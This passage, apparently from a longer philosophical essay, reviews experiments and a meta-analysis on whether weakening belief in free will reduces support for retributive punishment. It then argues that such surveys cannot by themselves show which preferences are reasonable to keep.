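If people want wrongdoers to suffer because the wrongdoers acted freely, people who stop believing in free will should want this less but want protection just as much. Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction in *Free Will and Punishment*. In a survey of 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will gave more support to punishment as retribution, but no more or less to punishment that aims at good consequences.

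An experiment with 46 students then separated retribution almost completely from other reasons to punish. The students read either a passage against free will from Crick's book or a neutral passage from the same book, and then a story about a man who had beaten another man to death. The killer would first receive two years of treatment that was nearly certain to reform him. The prosecution and the defense agreed that the treatment would prevent him from offending again, and that locking him up afterward wouldn't deter anyone else. The students then decided how long he should spend in prison after the treatment. Those who had read the passage against free will recommended about five years on average, compared with about ten for the others.

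Five years is still a long time to imprison someone for no benefit. But a short passage probably left most of these students believing in free will much as before, so we shouldn't conclude that they stopped believing in it and kept their wish for retribution.

In another experiment, 88 students read magazine-style articles that never mentioned free will. Some read about brain research that suggested mechanical causes of behavior, and the others read about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who read about the brain research blamed the offender less and recommended shorter sentences. Their belief in free will was only slightly lower than the other group's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

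Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, messages against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. They lowered belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, by about the same amount, so these experiments may test more than the effect of doubting free will.

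Effects on behavior were much less certain. In the table, a positive number for cheating means that people cheated more after reading arguments against free will, and a negative number for punishment means that they punished less.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |

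Small studies tended to report large effects and large studies none, which often happens when researchers publish only their successes. A statistical correction for this reduced both effects to zero, though the correction is unreliable with so few experiments.

A rough calculation shows how little anyone should have expected. In the survey by Shariff and colleagues, a difference of one standard deviation in belief in free will went with a difference of 0.24 standard deviations in support for retribution. If the belief causes the support, and the experiments change the belief by 0.29, they should change support for retribution by about

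0.24 × 0.29 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, an experiment needs about 3,200 people in each group. The 46 students differed by 0.82 standard deviations, which is more than a shift of 0.29 in belief could explain even if retribution followed belief perfectly. Chance, or something else about the passage, probably contributed. But the interval for punishment in the combined data includes an effect of −0.07, so those data don't show that belief in free will makes no difference. The experiments have mostly tested what people do when they become slightly less sure of it.

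Newer work hasn't changed this much. *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning*, a registered report whose plan the journal reviewed in advance, again lowered people's belief in free will and found no effect on how they learned. Genschow and colleagues also describe a study in which reading arguments against free will shifted professional judges' beliefs but not their judgments. But FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* records a successful 2024 replication of a study linking the belief to how people explain what others do.

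Surveys also repeatedly find that people who believe more strongly in free will favor retribution more. But people may believe in free will partly because they want to punish. According to FORRT's *Free to punish*, attempts to replicate the evidence for this had mixed results, though people again attributed more free will to someone who behaved badly than to someone who did nothing wrong.

If the wish to punish does persist, any of the explanations other than a concern for origins might account for it. The readers may still mostly believe in free will, and the effect of reading a passage fades even within an experiment. Or blame may never have depended on libertarian free will. Genschow and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which ordinary people think that someone can be free even if determinism is true. They also suggest that people may have firm moral convictions about cheating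 that they keep separate from any theory of free will. People might do this out of habit or because they have other reasons for those convictions.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow people through a real change of mind, perhaps students who come to reject free will during a long course on it. They would measure how confident the students were, and use stories like the one about the reformed killer to remove every other purpose of punishment. Then they would ask those who still wanted prison whether they endorsed that wish or would rather not have it. Shariff and colleagues found that undergraduates' average support for retribution fell after a neuroscience course, but this doesn't explain why some students still supported it.

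### From what people do to what they should do

The study of Tibetan Buddhists shows that these two questions can have very different answers, because it measured something close to both. The researchers asked 30 senior Buddhist scholars to fill in the questionnaire on death as a good Buddhist ought to. The scholars' average for fear of self-annihilation was 2.2, far below the monastics'. The scholars may still have understood Buddhism correctly despite the monastics' fear, but their answers describe only what one tradition recommends, so they don't show that people ought to be unafraid.

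Even if most people keep a preference after they reject the difference behind it, that does not by itself show that keeping it is reasonable. It would show this only if any preference that most people keep after learning the facts were reasonable, which no survey can establish and which looks false. A woman who has given up all her superstitions may still pay extra to avoid a hotel room on the thirteenth floor. If nearly everyone did the same, hotels would have a good reason to skip the number, but a room would be no worse for being on that floor.

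A better premise would cover only preferences that people still endorse after fully accepting the facts and thinking the matter over. This excludes the woman in the hotel if she considers her unease silly. But the premise is still a claim about what is reasonable, and it too has exceptions. A thousand people could calmly go on buying certificates of a soul while certain that there was no such difference, and they would still get nothing for their money.

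The evidence can, however, test factual claims that philosophers rely on when they recommend a response. Smilansky's defense of illusion depends partly on whether people behave worse without it, and so far there is little sign that they do, at least after brief exposure to arguments against free will. If future studies found that they did, that would be a reason to present those arguments carefully, but not evidence that anyone has libertarian free will or that a robber deserves to suffer.

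Experiments can also show how hard advice is to follow. If argument alone doesn't remove the fear of self-annihilation, telling a frightened monk that his fear has no object won't help much. But he could still act on his beliefs and give the stranger the medicine, even while terrified of death.

Finally, a person can use the same methods to find out what she has been valuing. The goblet experiment separates an object's material from its history, which usually go together, and people can often run a similar test themselves. The man with the vitamins could buy the synthetic brand that pays fruit growers and see whether he misses anything. If he doesn't, he has learned that he cared about the growers, though he still has to decide whether supporting them is worth $2 a bottle.
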